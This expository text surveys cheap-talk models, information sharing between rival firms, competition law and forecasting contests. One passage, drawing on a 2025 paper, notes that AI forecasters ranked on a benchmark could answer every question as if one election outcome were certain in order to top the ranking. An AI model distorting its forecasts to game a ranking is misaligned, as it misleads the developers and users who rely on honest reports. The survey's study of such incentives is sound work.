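The intervals get wider toward the top because A wants B to choose a higher action, which makes high claims less credible. If A wants a slightly lower action instead, the pattern reverses. With a downward bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.7, and "above 70 percent" is the more precise of the two messages.

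Sobel and Crawford prove that every equilibrium of their model divides the scale into intervals in this way. (The theorem is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired errors in the original proof.) They also show that B learns more when the two sides' preferences are closer, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

A is worse off because its reports lack credibility. Its average loss is B's average squared error plus b². With b = 0.1, A loses 0.041 on average, compared with 0.01 if B always knew p exactly. Before learning p, A would therefore prefer to commit to reporting it exactly, but once it knew p it would want to exaggerate.

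### Getting out of babbling

A and B may not reach the most informative equilibrium, since babbling is an equilibrium too. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) describes a test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that favours the informative one. An equilibrium fails the test if A, when its belief is 0, would prove this to B given the chance. With b = 0.1, A would then like B to choose 0.1. Under babbling B chooses 0.5, so A would rather prove its belief and have B choose 0, and babbling fails. In the two-interval equilibrium, with the cut at 0.3, B chooses 0.15, which A prefers to 0, so this equilibrium passes.

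Chen, Kartik and Sobel also consider games in which lying reduces the sender's payoff, focusing on equilibria where higher beliefs lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions. In the limit as that reduction shrinks to zero, these equilibria pass the test. This suggests that a score far too small to stop A from shading might still help the two sides avoid babbling.

Exact reports are possible if A's beliefs can take only certain values, spaced far enough apart. In one of Wolitzky's examples, p can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If b is 3/16 and A believes p is 0, A gains by claiming 0.25, because B's action is then 1/16 from A's ideal instead of 3/16. If b is less than 1/8, A does better by telling the truth, because the same claim would leave B's action further from A's ideal. For a fixed b, exact reports become impossible again once the values are close enough together.

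### When interests are opposed

In a zero-sum situation, such as a bet between A and B, cheap talk can't change what either side expects to earn. A's messages can't lower what B expects, because B can ignore them, and they can't raise it, because A can send messages unrelated to what it knows. Wolitzky points out that this argument requires the gains and losses to cancel exactly, so it doesn't cover two parties that rank the outcomes in opposite order but differ in how much they care about them.

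Cheap talk fails in the two-firm example even though the example is not zero-sum (A's lie gains it 900 and costs B only 600). If two messages led B to different estimates of demand, A would always send the one that led to the lower estimate, whether demand was weak or strong. Every message A sends must therefore have the same effect, so B still puts even odds on weak and strong demand and sells 30 units.

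This also hurts A when demand is weak. B sells 30 units and A earns 225, but A would earn 400 if B believed the truth.

A sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth can be informative in other settings. Equilibrium requires only that every message it sends gives it the same payoff, and quite different actions by the receiver can sometimes give it the same payoff. In Wolitzky's example, with A as the seller, A offers B two products, and each is equally likely to be the one that suits B. A earns 1 if B buys product 1 and 2 if B buys product 2. B buys a product only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the product suits it, so without advice it buys nothing.

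Suppose A always recommends product 2 when it suits B, and also recommends it a third of the time when product 1 suits B. A recommendation of product 2 is then right exactly 75 percent of the time. B is indifferent about following it, and follows it half the time. A recommendation of product 1 is always right, and B always follows it. A expects to earn 1 from either message, so it has no reason to change this pattern.

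*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) gives the general rule that a sender can get a given payoff above what it would get by staying silent if some way of disclosing its information would give it at least that payoff after every message. In the example, A would earn either 1 or 2 under full disclosure, so it can get 1. It does this by making the more profitable recommendation less reliable.

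### Comparative claims

A may also be able to say truthfully how two quantities compare, even if it would like to mislead B about the size of each. Suppose demand for product X and demand for product Y are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A wants B's estimates of both to be low. If B believes the statement "X will sell less than Y", its estimate for X falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but its estimate for Y rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If A cares equally about the two estimates, it gains nothing by lying about which product will sell less.

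Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that some statement by A about the values of two products is credible even if A cares much more about one of them. Each possible pair of values is a point in a square. A line through the centre divides the square, and A says which side contains the true pair. If one answer is better for A, rotating the line by half a turn swaps the two sides and makes that answer the worse one. At some angle in between, the two answers must be equally good for A, so A has no reason to lie.

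In one of their examples, a news network wants its audience to take two scandals seriously and cares four times as much about the first. With uniform values, messages based on the line that makes the network indifferent move the audience's estimate by only 6 points for the first scandal, which the network most wants to exaggerate, and by 24 points in the opposite direction for the second.

Credible comparisons can help or hurt the sender. When a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one, saying which is better raises the chance of a sale, in one example from 1/2 to 2/3. But in an auction with two bidders who value different features of an object, naming its stronger feature lowers the expected price from 1/2 to 4/9, because the bidder who cares less about that feature bids less and sets the price. With four or more bidders, the seller gains from naming it.

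The theorem assumes that A's preferences over B's estimates don't depend on the truth, but in the two-firm example they do. A sells more when demand is strong, so it gains more from keeping B's sales down in a strong market than in a weak one. Suppose the firms compete in two such markets, and A says which is weaker, tossing a coin if they are the same. If B believes "Y is weaker", it puts the chance of strong demand at 75 percent in X and 25 percent in Y, and sells 35 units in X and 25 in Y. When X is strong and Y is weak, A earns a total of 2,112.50 by honestly saying "Y is weaker". If A falsely said "X is weaker" and B believed it, B would sell 25 units in X and 35 in Y, and A would earn 2,412.50.

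No other message about the two markets would work either. A prefers messages that make B sell less where demand is strong, but if B understands the messages, it sells more there. Comparisons therefore let rivals share forecasts honestly only if A's gain from B's pessimism about a product is about the same however well the product will sell.

Even then, the equilibrium may be fragile. A is exactly indifferent between its messages, so Wolitzky argues that a slight private preference for one of B's actions could determine what A says. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that informative talk can survive some departures from their assumptions, for example if A's preferences are very probably the ones B expects. Comparisons can also be slanted even when the two sides agree on much. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser shares the decision-maker's view of several projects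 but ignores the value of rejecting them all. The adviser then leans toward projects that look better to the decision-maker, sometimes even when both would prefer another.

### Two audiences

A company may want its competitors to expect weak demand and its investors to expect strong demand. Farrell and Gibbons studied messages sent to two audiences in 1989. In Wolitzky's summary of the main trade-off, speaking in public can make a sender more credible but can also destroy credibility the sender would have had in private.

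The interval model shows both effects. Suppose A cares equally about investors and B, and wants investors to act 0.3 above its belief and B to act 0.3 below it. If A reports to each privately, it can convey nothing to either, because both biases are larger than 1/4. If both hear the same report, the biases cancel and A can convey its exact belief.

Now suppose A has no conflict with the investors and wants B to act 0.6 below A's belief. A can tell the investors everything in private, but its average bias in public is 0.3, so neither audience learns anything from a public forecast. A public forecast is thus more believable to a rival than a private one only if A also wants to mislead another listener in the opposite direction by a similar amount.

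### Several senders

B might instead consult several forecasters with different interests. Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied two experts who have the same information and speak in turn. Consulting both helps when they are biased in opposite directions, but not when they are biased in the same direction.

In some settings B can get the whole truth from two senders by threatening to punish disagreement. B acts on their reports if they match and otherwise takes an action that both senders dislike, so neither gains by lying alone. But B must be willing to carry out the threat, which requires some belief under which the disliked action is its best choice. Honest mistakes would also trigger the punishment.

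Battaglini (2002) tested for this problem by supposing that each sender has a small chance of observing a random value instead of the truth. If the senders report on a single number and both have large biases, they will not be fully honest. If they report on two or more numbers, they usually will be, because B can ask each sender about something that sender has no stake in. For example, if one forecaster wants to distort only the outlook for X and another only the outlook for Y, B can ask the first about Y and the second about X. Ambrus and Takahashi later showed that this can fail when the possible values are bounded, because some pairs of reports are then impossible. Probabilities are bounded, so this may matter for forecasts.

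For rivals, the larger difficulty is finding a second sender. A's forecast is often valuable because it draws on private information, such as A's order book, that no other forecaster has.

### Competing AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI models whose makers have their own agendas. In one example, a doctor consults models built by several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get better but also prefers its own drugs. The companies gain sales at each other's expense, so these preferences cancel out in the average of their payoffs, which leaves the doctor's goal of getting patients better.

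Their general condition is that the user's payoff lies close to the *convex hull* of the advisers' payoffs. This means that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, with no negative weights, matches the user's payoff to within ε for every action and every state of the world, after adding a constant. No single adviser needs to share the user's goals. If one adviser speaking frankly could lead the user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user's payoff is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a perfectly aligned adviser.

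The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching to complete frankness. The user would take the same action whichever adviser switched, so every adviser likes the equilibrium at least as much as that one frank outcome. Averaging the advisers' payoffs with the weights from the condition gives the user's own payoff, so the user also does at least as well in equilibrium as under frankness, up to the error.

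Collina and colleagues checked the condition on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion surveys. People provided the film ratings and survey answers, while a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human in the ethical judgments. In each case, a weighted combination of the AI advisers' answers came closer to the target than any single adviser's answers did.

This result concerns several advisers and one listener, and it is little help to two rivals. When B has only A to consult, the weighted average contains only A's payoff, so the condition requires A to want what B wants. Adding a third competitor that would also like B to sell less doesn't help, because no average of the two competitors' payoffs resembles B's. Unlike senders of cheap talk, the advisers also commit to how they will answer before the conversation begins, for example by deploying a fixed version of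 an AI model.

### Noise and mediators

A message can carry more information if it is sometimes lost or altered. Blume, Board and Kawamura showed this for messages that may get lost, and Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani (2009) worked out the best a trusted mediator can do by randomly altering A's reports.

A bias of 1/4 is just large enough to make direct talk useless, but a mediator can still help. A tells the mediator whether its belief is below or above 1/6. The mediator always passes on "below", but it passes on "above" only nine times out of ten and otherwise tells B "below". B knows this, so after "below" it chooses 0.25 instead of the 0.083 it would choose if the message were reliable. After "above" it chooses 0.583. When A believes exactly 1/6, its ideal action is 0.417, halfway between B's two choices, so A has no reason to lie whether its belief is below or above 1/6. B's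 average squared error is 0.0625, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing.

The noise works because it makes A more willing to send the low message. Without it, B would respond to "below" with an action so low that A would avoid saying "below" even when it was true. According to Wolitzky, a mediator can help for any bias below 1/2, twice the limit for direct talk.

A and B can sometimes do without the mediator by talking in stages and letting chance decide whether the conversation goes on. They can create the chance event themselves. Each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and they use the last two digits of the sum, which neither can control. Krishna and Morgan (2004) give an example with b = 0.1:

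1. A says whether its belief is above or below 0.2.
2. If it is above, the conversation continues with probability 5/9.
3. If the conversation continues, A says whether its belief is above or below 0.4.

When A's belief is slightly above 0.2, A hopes to reach the last step, because B would then choose 0.3, which is close to A's ideal. But if the conversation stops early, B chooses 0.6, which is much too high for A. This risk keeps A from claiming that its belief is above 0.2 when it is below. Compared with a single message, the conversation reduces B's average squared error only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. For biases below 1/8, no mediator could do better than the best conversation of this kind.

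None of this helps in the two-firm example. A would choose whichever report made B sell the least on average, whether demand was strong or weak, so B would learn nothing about demand from A's reports, even with noise added.

### What people do in the laboratory

People reveal more than these equilibria allow. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a version of the Crawford–Sobel game for money. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability) and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most by matching the secret number, and senders earned the most if the receiver chose a number that was higher by a known amount d. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, who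 switched between roles at random. No two participants played together more than once, so no one could build a reputation with a particular partner.

The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 between the secret number and the message means the messages tracked the number perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means babbling.

| Bias, d | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual | Receiver's average points: predicted | Actual |
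|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as the conflict grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies. But they stayed informative even at d = 4, where the only equilibrium is babbling. After the message "5", for instance, the secret number averaged 3.25, whereas it would have averaged 5 if the messages had carried no information.

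Despite this extra honesty, receivers at d = 4 earned less than the 71.6 points they could have expected by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The senders earned 36.9 points, more than the predicted 29.5. The messages contained information, but receivers trusted them too much. A receiver that hears "5" from such senders should choose something closer to 3.

Cai and Wang explain much of the pattern by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. Others think a step further, so senders add d to the number and receivers subtract it. About three quarters of the participants fitted one of the types in this scheme. The behaviour did not fade with practice, at least over the 31 rounds of one session. *Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) found similar overcommunication among participants in Taiwan. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani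 Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models in the Crawford–Sobel game also reveal too much.

Students playing once with a stranger for ten to thirty dollars may be more candid than a company's forecaster. B can use that candour only if it knows roughly how many senders like A tell the truth and how much the others exaggerate. A principal that can choose or instruct its own forecaster can change both.

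## When rivals gain from sharing the truth

Two rivals may fail to exchange forecasts even if neither can lie, because one of them may be better off if neither shares. They may also fail when both would profit from the truth, because each would lie once the other trusted it, so neither can believe an unchecked report. The two failures need different remedies, since better rules for honesty won't make a firm willing to give away an advantage.

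### Truth or silence in the two-firm example

Suppose that before A's forecaster learns the strength of demand, A has to decide whether it will always report honestly or never report. If it never reports, B sells 30 units, as before. A sells 45 units in a strong market and 15 in a weak one, so it earns 2,025 or 225, an average of 1,125. B earns 1,350 or 450, an average of 900. If A's forecaster always reports honestly, each firm earns 1,600 or 400, an average of 1,000.

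If A shares the truth, B therefore gains 100 and A loses 125. They can't agree on a price, since B would pay at most 100 and A would want at least 125.

A sells 30 units on average whether or not B is informed, but its earnings equal the square of its sales, so it earns more when its sales vary more. An uninformed B leaves A free to sell a lot when demand is strong, whereas an informed B expands in the same markets as A, so A's sales vary only between 20 and 40.

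Customers would gain 87.50 on average from honest sharing, because the total supply would follow demand more closely. Their gain and B's gain of 100 add up to more than A's loss, but the customers are not part of the bargain.

A might hope for a forecast in return. Suppose a is 90, plus or minus 15 that only A can foresee, plus or minus 15 that only B can foresee. Each firm earns 956 on average if both stay silent, and 950 if they pool what they know. Pooling lets each firm plan better, but its competitor also plans better, and here that harm slightly outweighs the benefit.

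### Quantities or prices, demand or costs

This result depends on how the firms compete and on what they know. In *Duopoly information equilibrium*, Vives (1984) studied two firms with private information about the demand they both face. If they sell substitutes and choose quantities, as A and B do, each does best by withholding its information, whatever the other does. If they choose prices instead, each does best by sharing it. In Gal-Or's *Information transmission* (1986), the private information is about each firm's own costs, and both results reverse.

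Variants of the two-firm example show the same pattern. When the firms set prices, each firm's sales equal the strength of demand, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. When demand is uncertain, its strength is either 120 or 60, as before. When A's cost is uncertain, the strength of demand is fixed at 90, A's cost per unit is either 0 or 30, and B's is 0. In every row, only A has private information. The rows describe different markets, so the amounts are comparable only within a row.

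| Firms choose | A knows | A earns: silence | A earns: truth | B earns: silence | B earns: truth | A wants B to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Demand | 1,125 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | Demand is weak |
| Prices | Demand | 3,825 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 | Demand is strong |
| Quantities | Its own cost | 456 | 500 | 1,225 | 1,250 | A's cost is low |
| Prices | Its own cost | 2,865 | 2,858 | 3,844 | 3,848 | A's cost is high |

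A gains from telling B the truth if it makes B less aggressive when A has the most to earn. When the firms set prices and demand is strong, an informed B charges more, which sends customers to A. When they choose quantities and A's cost is low, an informed B sells less, which leaves room for A to expand. In the other two rows, the truth makes B more aggressive when A has the most to earn.

Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, brought nearly all such models into one framework. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain the results of the version published in 1996. A disclosure can teach rivals about the discloser's situation, which raises the discloser's profit. It can also teach them about their own. That helps the discloser if firms respond to a rival's increase with an increase, as they usually do with prices, and hurts it if they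 respond with a cut, as they usually do with quantities. News about shared demand does both, and for firms competing in quantities the harm is larger. (The last row of the table lies outside the formula that Currarini and Feri present, because there B's price affects how many units A has to make, and so A's total cost.)

Less direct competition can make an exchange worthwhile. In Raith's model, firms that pool information about shared demand gain if

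(effect of a rival's sales on a firm's price) / (effect of its own sales) < 2/(n + 1)

under quantity competition, with n the number of firms and the effects scaled so that identical products give a ratio of 1. The limit is 2/3 for two firms and 1/5 for nine. In the pooling example above, the ratio was 1. If a unit sold by B lowers A's price only half as much as a unit sold by A, pooling raises each firm's average earnings from 1,352 to 1,368. Two forecasters whose principals sell rather different products may thus have a reason to exchange forecasts that close competitors lack. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, finds that exchange also pays when costs rise steeply enough with output, and that customers then benefit too.

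### When firms can lie

Most of these models assume that a firm can hide its information but can't falsify it, and that it decides whether to share before learning it. Without those assumptions, the last column of the table matters. Suppose the firms set prices and demand is weak. If A claims that demand is strong and B believes it, B charges 80 instead of 40. A then charges 50 and earns 2,500 instead of 1,600, while B's earnings fall from 1,600 to 400. Both firms would have agreed to share honestly before learning demand, but A has a reason to break that agreement once it knows demand is weak.

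Ziv examined this problem in 1993 for two firms that choose quantities and know their own costs, a case in which both would gain from sharing the truth. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014) recount the result in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*. If each firm believed the other's announcements, every firm would announce the lowest possible cost, whatever its real cost, to get the other to produce less. So neither would believe the other, and the exchange would fail. The announcements are hard to check because a firm's cost records are internal and outside auditors don't examine them. A contract that punished false announcements might itself violate antitrust law.

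Ziv's remedy is to attach a payment to each announcement. A firm that claims a low cost must pay a sum that only a low-cost firm would find worth paying. The rivals can pay each other, so the money need not be wasted, but in some cases the payments still cost more than the exchange of information is worth.

Goltsman and Pavlov show that a neutral go-between can sometimes get rivals to share information honestly without payments. In their example, two firms each have high or low costs, and a low-cost firm always produces as much as it can. Both report their costs privately to the go-between, which makes an announcement only if both say their costs are high. Suppose each firm is 70 percent likely to have low costs and can make at most 0.9 units. A high-cost firm expects to earn 0.035 if both are honest. If the firms announced their costs directly to each other, a high-cost firm could raise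 this to 0.069 by claiming low costs. If it tells the same lie to the go-between, it expects only 0.032, because the go-between then announces nothing and the firm has to choose its output without knowing what its rival will do.

The lie hurts the firm only because the firm needs to know something about its rival. In the original two-firm example, A already knows how strong demand is and can work out what B will do, so a go-between has nothing to withhold from A.

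### Needing the rival's next idea

A firm may also depend on what its rival will do with the information. Engineers at competing companies sometimes discuss their work, although each could mislead the other. Economists have modelled this as a conversation in which two competitors take turns adding ideas. Each idea lowers the production costs of whichever firm has it, and neither can think of the next idea without an honest account of the last one. If one firm shares a false idea, the other won't discover this until after the conversation, but it also won't come up with anything useful to share in return.

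Let m be the share of each firm's customers that both firms compete for, c the chance that the listener thinks of a next idea, and d the value of each idea as a fraction of the previous idea's value. Suppose A has just had an idea that would save it an amount v.

If A keeps the idea to itself, it has a cost advantage of v over B on the contested customers, which is worth mv. If it shares the idea, it gives up this advantage, but there is a chance c of a reply worth dv, a chance c² of a further idea worth d²v, and so on. These add up to

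v × cd/(1 − cd)

A profits from the later ideas only on its uncontested customers, a share 1 − m, since B also has them and competition passes the savings on to the contested customers. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if

(1 − m) × cd/(1 − cd) ≥ m

which simplifies to

cd ≥ m

If the listener has an 80 percent chance of adding something and each idea is worth 90 percent of the one before, two rivals can talk honestly as long as they compete for no more than 72 percent of their customers. This limit stays the same throughout the conversation because the value of keeping an idea and the value of the expected replies shrink at the same rate.

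This applies to forecasts only if a false report from A would spoil B's reply. That could happen if A's forecaster had shipping data that B's forecaster needed to combine with its own records to find a pattern neither could see alone. If B could send the same useful reply whatever A said, A would do better to lie, since it would get the reply anyway.

### Estimates of who would win a war

States on the edge of war may have the most to gain from honest exchange. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth an average of $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

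If each state is sure it would win, it values war at $80 and refuses anything less, so no split can satisfy both. Less extreme optimism can have the same effect. Two states that each put their chance of victory at 75 percent both want at least $55. A settlement becomes impossible in this example once the two estimates add up to more than 140 percent.

The estimates can't both be right, and Fearon argues that fully rational leaders would agree if they had the same information. If they shared what they knew about their own forces and plans, they could settle on one estimate and find a division that both preferred to war. Both sides could gain from this, unlike A and B in the original example.

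But the estimate also affects who gets the larger share. If one state persuades its rival that it has a 70 percent chance of winning instead of 50, the rival will expect to get $10 from war instead of $30, and may accept a share as small as $10. Each state therefore has a reason to exaggerate its strength. It may also have a reason to hide a real advantage, such as a plan the enemy could prepare for if it knew about it.

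Fearon analyses a simple version in which one state makes a demand, and the other, which alone knows how strong or how willing to fight it is, either gives in or goes to war. If the first state doesn't choose among demands at random, letting the second engage in cheap talk beforehand doesn't change the risk of war. Like A when it talks about demand, the second state would always say whatever served it best, which here means whatever led the first state to ask for the least. Mobilising troops can be more convincing, because a bluffing state would be more afraid to do it, but mobilisation can itself bring on a war.

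In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. The warning was true, but Russia would have had reason to give it even if it did not intend to fight. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon traces much of this disagreement to information that only Japan had.

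### Collusion and harm to customers

Firms that exchange forecasts may also be preparing to stop competing. Clarke (1983) found that, apart from two special cases, firms facing the same uncertain market never all want to pool their information unless they can also cooperate on strategy afterwards. In the two-firm example, if A and B both know the strength of demand and agree to act as a single seller, together they sell 60 units when demand is strong and 30 when it is weak. Each then earns 1,125 on average, which is the same as A earns under silence and 225 more than B does. B could now easily pay A to tell the truth. Customers would be 787.50 worse off on average than under silence.

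A cartel can also use reports that no one can check. Awaya and Krishna (2016) studied firms that can't see each other's prices or sales and are tempted to cut prices in secret. In their scheme, the firms keep prices high and regularly tell each other how much they have sold. As long as they charge similar prices, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so honest reports usually match. If the reports for a period are too far apart, the collusion ends. A firm that secretly cuts its price weakens the link between its sales and its rival's, so it can no longer predict the rival's report well enough to reliably invent a matching number. Under some conditions, exchanging these reports lets the firms sustain prices close to a monopoly's, which they could not do without communicating.

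Competition law therefore restricts exchanges between rivals even without an agreement on prices. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), an official note to the OECD, explains that an exchange can be illegal in itself if it could reduce uncertainty about what competitors will do. One message can be enough, because if A sends B commercially sensitive information and B stays in the market, the law presumes that B used it unless B publicly distances itself from the disclosure or reports it to the authorities. Information about the general state of an industry is usually not sensitive.

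According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023), the European Commission's guidelines list exchanges of demand and sales forecasts among their examples of restrictions "by object", the most serious category. Authorities can condemn these restrictions without assessing their effects and may punish them with heavy fines. In the two-firm example, an honest report from A to B could therefore be illegal even though it would leave customers better off on average. The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* warns that overly strict rules can discourage legitimate collaboration, while lax ones can help cartels.

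Delegating the exchange to software doesn't avoid these rules. The European Union compares sharing information with a competitor through a common algorithm to sharing it through a trade association or supplier. It regards a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, much like an employee. If two rivals hired the same forecasting service and it used each one's confidential sales data to advise the other, both rivals could be liable, and possibly the service too.

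The United States has no comparable list, and its guidance is changing. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* (2026) reports that they opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026. The agencies had also withdrawn health-care policy statements that described certain exchanges as safe. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that firms in other industries had relied on those statements too. Later in February 2026, the Justice Department told a court that it does not presume an exchange to be lawful even if the data are aggregated, anonymous and about the past. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest*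 (2026) explains that the legality of each exchange depends on a detailed inquiry into whether it harms competition.

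## Scoring rivals together and pooling through a neutral party

Scoring or compensating A's forecaster alone requires someone to pay for it, and in the two-firm example neither firm would. A group of forecasters needs no outside payer if the less accurate ones pay the more accurate ones. Alternatively, a sponsor can offer one fixed prize for them to compete for. In both cases A's reward depends on B's score as well as its own, so A may gain by making B's forecast worse.

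### Contests with one prize

Most forecasting contests add up each entrant's scores and give the prize to the entrant with the best total. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows that awarding the prize by rank weakens the incentive for honesty that a proper score provides. Suppose two forecasters believe an event has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it thinks is 20 percent likely. Reporting 0.95 instead worsens its expected Brier score, but it then wins whenever the event happens, which it thinks is 80 percent likely.

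Some entrants plan for this. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, modelled both the games and the forecasts that competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the same thing could happen when developers choose AI forecasters by their rank on a benchmark. Many questions may depend on one event, such as a presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the possible winners on every question, but one that answers everything as if a particular candidate were certain to win will do very well or very badly, and those that happened to pick the right candidate will be at the top of the ranking. In 2025 it was unclear whether AI forecasters did this, partly because their answers were not very consistent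 across questions.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the same reports and outcomes always produce the same winner. Such a contest has only a few possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must serve it equally well. They therefore draw the winner by lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

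1/n + (1/n) × (its own score − the average score of the others)

With two forecasters, A's chance of winning is 1/2 + (s_A − s_B)/2, where s_A and s_B are their scores. If A can't affect B's score, it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score. In the example above, the forecaster that believes the probability is 0.8 has a 50.5 percent chance of winning if it reports honestly and a 49.4 percent chance if it reports 0.95.

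The drawback is that accuracy barely affects who wins. On a single event with n forecasters, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win, and honesty remains the best strategy if the forecasters regard the events as unrelated.

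Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used a lottery of this kind, and they think the element of chance is an important reason. A lottery also needs many more events to find the best forecaster than an ordinary contest would if everyone were honest. Their own method involves no chance. It scores each forecaster against a blend of the others' predictions, weighted by how well those predictions fitted past outcomes, because a single outcome is a noisy guide to the right probability. On real forecasting data, this predicted later performance better than ordinary scoring did, but they have no direct proof that it makes honesty optimal. The method also needs many forecasters. With only two rivals, A would be scored against B's forecasts alone and would do best by guessing them.

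A lottery for a prize worth V gives each of two forecasters the same incentive as a Brier score of size V/2, so an outside stake distorts reports in the same way under either. In the two-firm example, limiting A's shading to one percentage point required a score of size 40,100. A lottery would need a prize of 80,200 to do the same, about fifty times what A earns in a strong market when it reports honestly.

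### Why contestants keep quiet

Contests also give forecasters a reason to withhold information from each other before they report. Even if A's principal has no other interest in what B does, anything that improves B's forecast lowers A's chance of winning the prize.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) looked at how often the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on the questions they forecast. One commented on 60 percent of them, but five commented on 6 percent or less. One top-ten forecaster said they commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." In a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, the organisers eventually required at least three comments from each participant. Sempere and Lawsen offer competition only as a natural hypothesis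 for the low rates. The rates don't prove it, because writing comments also takes time.

On platforms that display each person's forecast, a forecast of 100 percent from someone with a good record suggests that they know something, even if they don't explain it. Sharing also helps the sharer somewhat, since others will point out mistakes in a weak argument. But Sempere and Lawsen expect forecasters who share freely to fall behind those who only read, and the top ranks to gradually fill with people who share less.

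The same rewards favour misleading a competitor. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem in 2021, but they suggested that this might be only because forecasting contests were small. On PredictIt, a site where people bet on politics, fake polls had already confused bettors. After one unknown pollster reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. (The pollster may mainly have wanted attention.)

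Contests for AI forecasters have similar rewards. *Programming Prescience* (2026), an interview study with 15 people who build forecasting bots, describes a quarterly tournament in which the best bots split $50,000. The platform also runs a chat channel where the builders discuss strategy. Giving useful advice there can reduce a builder's own winnings.

### Wagers between forecasters

Two forecasters can reward accuracy without a sponsor by betting against each other. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, have each participant put money into a pot and report a probability. After the event, each gets back its wager multiplied by

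1 + its own score − the average score of all participants, weighted by their wagers

The payments always add up to the money in the pot. If A and B each wager m, A receives

m × [1 + (s_A − s_B)/2]

Suppose each wagers $100, A believes 0.7, B believes 0.5, and both report honestly under the Brier score.

| Outcome | A's score | B's score | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.91 | 0.75 | $8 | −$8 |
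| It doesn't happen | 0.51 | 0.75 | −$12 | $12 |

A expects to make 0.7 × $8 − 0.3 × $12 = $2. B, which assigns the two outcomes equal probability, also expects to make $2.

If B's report is already fixed, A does best by reporting honestly. Reporting r instead of 0.7 costs A an expected $50 × (r − 0.7)², and nothing A does can change B's score. No participant can lose more than its wager or gain by betting under several names. On some contest platforms, by contrast, a forecaster can improve its relative score by creating fake accounts that forecast badly. Lambert and colleagues prove that only a very narrow family of wagers has these and a few other basic properties.

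The guarantee fails if B sees A's report before making its own. Suppose B moves halfway from 0.5 toward whatever A reports. If A honestly reports 0.7, B reports 0.6 and A expects to make $0.50. If A instead reports 0.63, B reports 0.565 and A expects to make $0.67. Reporting slightly below its belief lowers A's own expected score very little, but it moves B's report further from the 0.7 that A believes is right.

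Talking before the bet is worse, because A can then tell B one forecast and report another. If A tells B 0.3, and B moves halfway toward it and reports 0.4, A can report 0.7 and expect to make $4.50. This kind of wager therefore works only if both reports are sealed and neither side has relied on the other's word beforehand, so the forecasters can't share what they know until they open the reports.

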